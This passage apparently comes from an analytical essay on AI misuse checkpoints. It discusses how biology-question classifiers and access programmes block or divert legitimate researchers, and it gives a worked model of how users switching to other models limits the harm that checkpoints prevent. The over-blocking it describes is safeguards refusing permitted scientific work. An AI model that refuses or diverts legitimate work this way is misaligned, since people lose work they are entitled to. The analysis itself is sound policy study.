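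This protection slows legitimate researchers down and leaves them with weaker tools. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026 it refined the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive access to some of its other models.

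OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that even approved security workers may find legitimate requests blocked. People without an institution are affected most. An independent researcher, however skilled, can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access but not for the higher tiers. Some of these researchers will presumably turn to open models, so checkpoints displace honest users too.

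Identity checks seem justified for capabilities that could help kill thousands of people and that nobody can get elsewhere. Requiring a passport from everyone who wants to write an invoice would be much harder to justify, because a fraudster could use a free model instead and only honest customers would show their documents.

### How much displacement changes the result

In the earlier worked example, the checkpoint stopped 24 of every 100 harmful workflows. Two invented values for s illustrate how many harms that might prevent. If the capability is hard to find elsewhere and only 20 per cent of stopped users succeed by another route, the checkpoint prevents about 19 harms. If a free model offers the same capability and 90 per cent succeed, it prevents about 2.

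| | s = 0.2 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms prevented per 100 workflows | 19.2 | 2.4 |
| The same, if recognition rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 28.8 | 3.6 |
| Gain from the better reviewers | 9.6 | 1.2 |

The same quality of review prevents eight times as much harm in the first case. Training reviewers to recognise more misuse also prevents eight times as much additional harm. Where s is 0.9, reducing it to 0.8 would double the number of harms prevented. To double that number by improving reach, the company would have to get every harmful workflow to its reviewers instead of half.
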